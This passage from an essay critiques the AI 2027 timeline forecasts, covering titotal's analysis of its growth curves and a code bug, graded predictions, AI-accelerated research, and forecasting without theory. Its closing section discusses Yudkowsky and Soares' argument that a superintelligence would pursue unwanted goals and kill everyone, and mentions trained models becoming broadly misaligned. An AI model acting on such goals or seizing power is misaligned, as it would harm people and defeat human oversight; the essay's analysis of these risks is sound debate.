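The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what it means for each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, and so on, so the time needed for *n* doublings is

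months = 4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings there are. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the two kinds of growth compare as follows:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, steady doubling | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
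| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| A trillion years | 52.8 | 238 | 44.8 |

On the faster curve, the present horizon and the required one hardly affect the forecast date. titotal points out that the curve would reach infinity at the same time even if the horizon started at a nanosecond. The date depends mainly on the 10% cut in each successive doubling time, because the time to reach infinity is the first doubling time divided by that figure. At 5% it would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. Lifland and Jurkovic originally used exactly 10% in every simulation, and Lifland added some uncertainty in a later version.

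The data can't settle the shape of the curve either. METR's series had 11 points at the time, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, each with three adjustable numbers. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a few months. The critique ends with six curves that someone could defend:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's horizon | Reaches Lifland's horizon |
|---|---|---|
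| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slow acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's steady long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

The team had also shared a graph as the AI 2027 prediction, though it did not come from the model. The graph left out the two earliest data points, and its caption gave 15% where the model used 10%. The team had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulations instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen. Lifland apologised for the graph. He defended adjusting fitted curves by judgment, but said the write-up should have made the adjustment clearer.

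The code also contained a bug in how it calculated the research speed-up. For a speed-up rising from 1.1 times now to 8.5 times at the end, the forecasters intended a halfway value of about 1.9, but the program produced about 3.1. Running the model backwards exposed the problem, because it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, far more than Jurkovic believed. Fixing the bug made the median date about nine months later.

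In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and his colleagues accept these corrections but defend the faster curve. Together, the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of the simpler method with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and his colleagues also like the six curves and say the section would have suited their own blog.

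Their main argument for the faster curve is that an AI more capable than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They add that long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as making plans and noticing mistakes, and that an AI with enough skill for a one-year task needs little more for a two-year one. titotal doubts this because models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

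The argument about skills is the closest the forecast comes to a claim about how networks learn. It concerns how a model's average loss relates to its particular abilities, which is not yet understood. Researchers could test the argument by checking whether models that improve at planning over a day also improve at planning over a month without further training. Until someone runs that test, 45% is a reasonable way to express doubt, but it is not a research finding.

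### Grading the forecast

The forecasters checked their predictions in public, which supporters of weak theories seldom do. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the pace in the story.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
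| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% at the time of the AI 2027 forecast. A prediction of no change would have been off by 2.5 points, while the AI 2027 forecast was 10.5 points too high. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated scores on this test.

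Measured against the horizon forecast, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the team had published. The graph is the fairer test because it was the prediction people saw before the result. The simulated path was picked out afterwards, although the simulation code had been public all along.

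The team also judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but many of these had little risk of being wrong. For example, the story predicted that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and the team concedes that the story's description of how companies train models was already true when the story came out.

For the end of 2026, the story implies a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and a typical simulation implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. In September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which would be well above the story's figure. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is below the story's $2.5 trillion.

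The predicted time horizon will be harder to grade. It is three working weeks, or 120 hours, and METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The forecast depends more on METR's measurements than on any others.

The team's dates have moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI would help research before then. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update made the team's dates slightly earlier again. It is sensible to revise a forecast as evidence arrives, but a median that can move by more than a year in one quarter is not a precise prediction.

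The original forecast also did not claim to be precise. After allowing for influences outside the models, Lifland gave an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic gave 2026 to 2040. If any date from 2025 to 2050 was plausible beforehand, a hit would score about .04 on Meehl's corroboration index for Lifland's range and .44 for Jurkovic's. Marin's loss forecast scored .96 even when the plausible range was very narrow. Lifland and Jurkovic were honest to give wide ranges, but hardly any date could then count against the forecast.

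### Research that speeds up research

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. When titotal removed this assumption from the original version of Lifland's preferred method, Lifland's median date moved four years later. The predicted speedup was also among the forecast's worst results for 2025. A team member explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that it scored low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the outset, not because the speedup had grown slowly since.

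Better programming tools speed up AI progress by less than they raise researchers' productivity. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that AI able to do hours-long tasks might make researchers 50% more productive. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power, so software might improve only 15% faster. In their model, software accounts for half of all progress and growth in computing power for the other half, so AI progress as a whole would be about 7.5% faster.

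Even the effect of AI tools on programmers' productivity is uncertain. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median estimate was that the tools doubled their coding speed. The tools had improved since the trial, so this estimate could be right, but the trial shows why self-reports are poor evidence.

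The larger question is whether the feedback could keep itself going if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Economists express this with a parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same machines, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the rate of research. But later discoveries are harder to make. Together these give

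time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates by itself. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Takes 2.8 times as long |
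| 1 | Takes the same time |
| 1.2 (middle estimate) | Takes 11% less time |
| 3.6 | Takes 39% less time |

This range includes both research that soon slows sharply and research that keeps accelerating. The formula also assumes that AI researchers can make progress without more computing power for their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data on AI companies' spending. One version of their analysis implied that labour could easily replace computing power, and the other implied that it hardly could.

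Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Progress could still speed up rapidly later, because the effect depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI did half of the research instantly and people did the other half at the old pace, research would go only twice as fast. The last tasks that need people therefore matter more than the first ones AI takes over, and no theory predicts which tasks will be last.

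### Forecasting without a theory

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a probability deserves trust only if it comes from a record of similar past events, as an insurer's does, or from a theory, and that any other probability is a feeling expressed as a number. They were writing about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but their argument applies equally to forecasts of when a superhuman coder will arrive. There is no record of past superhuman coders, and the inputs to AI 2027 show that its forecast was not based on a theory of neural networks.

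That leaves extrapolation, which they also distrust. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an early post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, accuses researchers of ignoring the differences between problems and assuming that past trends will continue. Many trends have continued since then, and extrapolation worked for Marin's loss forecast. But Marin extended its curve by a factor of only 300 in computing power. Getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 years requires extending METR's trend by a factor of 80,000, based on 11 data points and with no agreement on the shape of the curve.

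The AI 2027 team replies that people can't avoid forecasting. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A person who ignores AI because its future is too speculative is in effect assuming that it won't matter for decades. Forecasters have to rely partly on judgment, and he and his colleagues think "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". In December 2025 they added a notice to the original forecast saying it relies substantially on intuition. *The practical value of flawed models* argues similarly, praising titotal's technical work but finding the philosophical conclusions overconfident.

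Flawed models can do harm. For decades, editions of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook projected that Soviet output would overtake that of the United States, and later editions postponed the date but kept the prediction. A reader with no model might have come closer to the truth. The risk is greater if a model leaves out difficulties that nobody has noticed yet. *Comments on AI 2027* makes this criticism of the RE-Bench method, saying that people have a poor record of listing the gaps between a benchmark and real work, and that new gaps appear once AI has crossed the old ones. In the team's forecasts, Lifland allowed 5.5 months for unknown gaps, Jurkovic 3 and the professional forecasters 14.7.

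Meehl's preference for formulas over judgment lends little support to the AI 2027 model. Researchers had checked those formulas against recorded outcomes, whereas the model's weights come from its authors' judgment and there have been no outcomes to fit them to, so the model is closer to a clinician's reasoning written down.

Writing a forecast down lets other people find its errors, such as the bug titotal found. An earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra is another example. Its estimates of spending and of the price of computing power turned out fairly well, but it assumed that software efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates give a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's explanation that the 30% came mainly from a study of an easy image-recognition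 task. Cotra had named this as her least certain input, so a reader in 2020 could have known where the forecast was weakest, though not whether the estimate would prove too high or too low.

The modellers make a persuasive case for publishing their forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about how far to rely on the results. If the inputs are guesses, the output can show what follows from them and which guess deserves more research, but it adds little evidence about the date.

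### Ice and avalanches

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when their timing and the path to them are not. For example, an ice cube in warm water will melt, though no one can predict where each molecule will go. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would similarly kill everyone, whichever company builds it and whenever that happens. Their reasons are that training doesn't give developers precise control over what a system ends up wanting, that very few of the things it might want are compatible with human survival, and that it would be able to get what it wants.

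Melting is a convergent process in Meehl's sense, because the ice melts even if someone stirs the water or drops the cube in a different place. We know this from thermodynamics and from having seen ice melt. An avalanche, Meehl's example of a divergent process, may bury one village or another, but it always runs downhill. A process can therefore be divergent in one respect and convergent in another. The question is whether small differences could change whether humans survive, as they can change which village is buried, or whether the outcome is more like the avalanche's downhill direction, which they don't change.

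To answer it, we would first need to know how much the goals of trained systems vary, and whether they vary less as the systems become more capable. The evidence so far suggests that networks converge more in ability than in character. Networks trained from different random seeds usually reached similar accuracy, but in three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models only one of two seeds led to broad misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this variety doesn't help if every variant is dangerous. So we need to know what share of the possible outcomes would be safe, and no one has a way to measure that for systems that don't exist yet.

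We would also need to know whether people's reactions push development back on course. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a correction of this sort. If warnings reliably lead to corrections in time, development could converge on something safe. If a company that holds back only loses its place to one that doesn't, the danger would remain. The value of *r* matters too, because a value well above 1 would let a small lead grow quickly and leave little time for corrections. AI 2027 treats this stage as divergent, since its two endings follow from different decisions by governments, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a decision not to build the system would change the result.

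Their prediction is risky in Meehl's sense, because it rules out every future in which people live alongside a superintelligence made this way. But it can't be shown false until someone builds one, and if it were correct, nobody would be left to record that. It could gain support earlier if they derived predictions about weaker systems that other accounts don't make. For example, they could say in advance how the rate of unwanted goals should change with capability when developers train against them.

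The physicists who built the first atomic bomb knew the state of the device and had a theory that had passed many smaller tests, including a working reactor in 1942. Even so, the guesses in their betting pool on the size of the first explosion ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the bomb yielded a little over 20,000. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that someone can foresee an explosion without knowing its exact size, but they lack the smaller tests that made the physicists' confidence reasonable. The AI 2027 team has measurements of the present state but no theory that turns them into a date. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, but without a theory nobody can be confident that progress will be slow, either.
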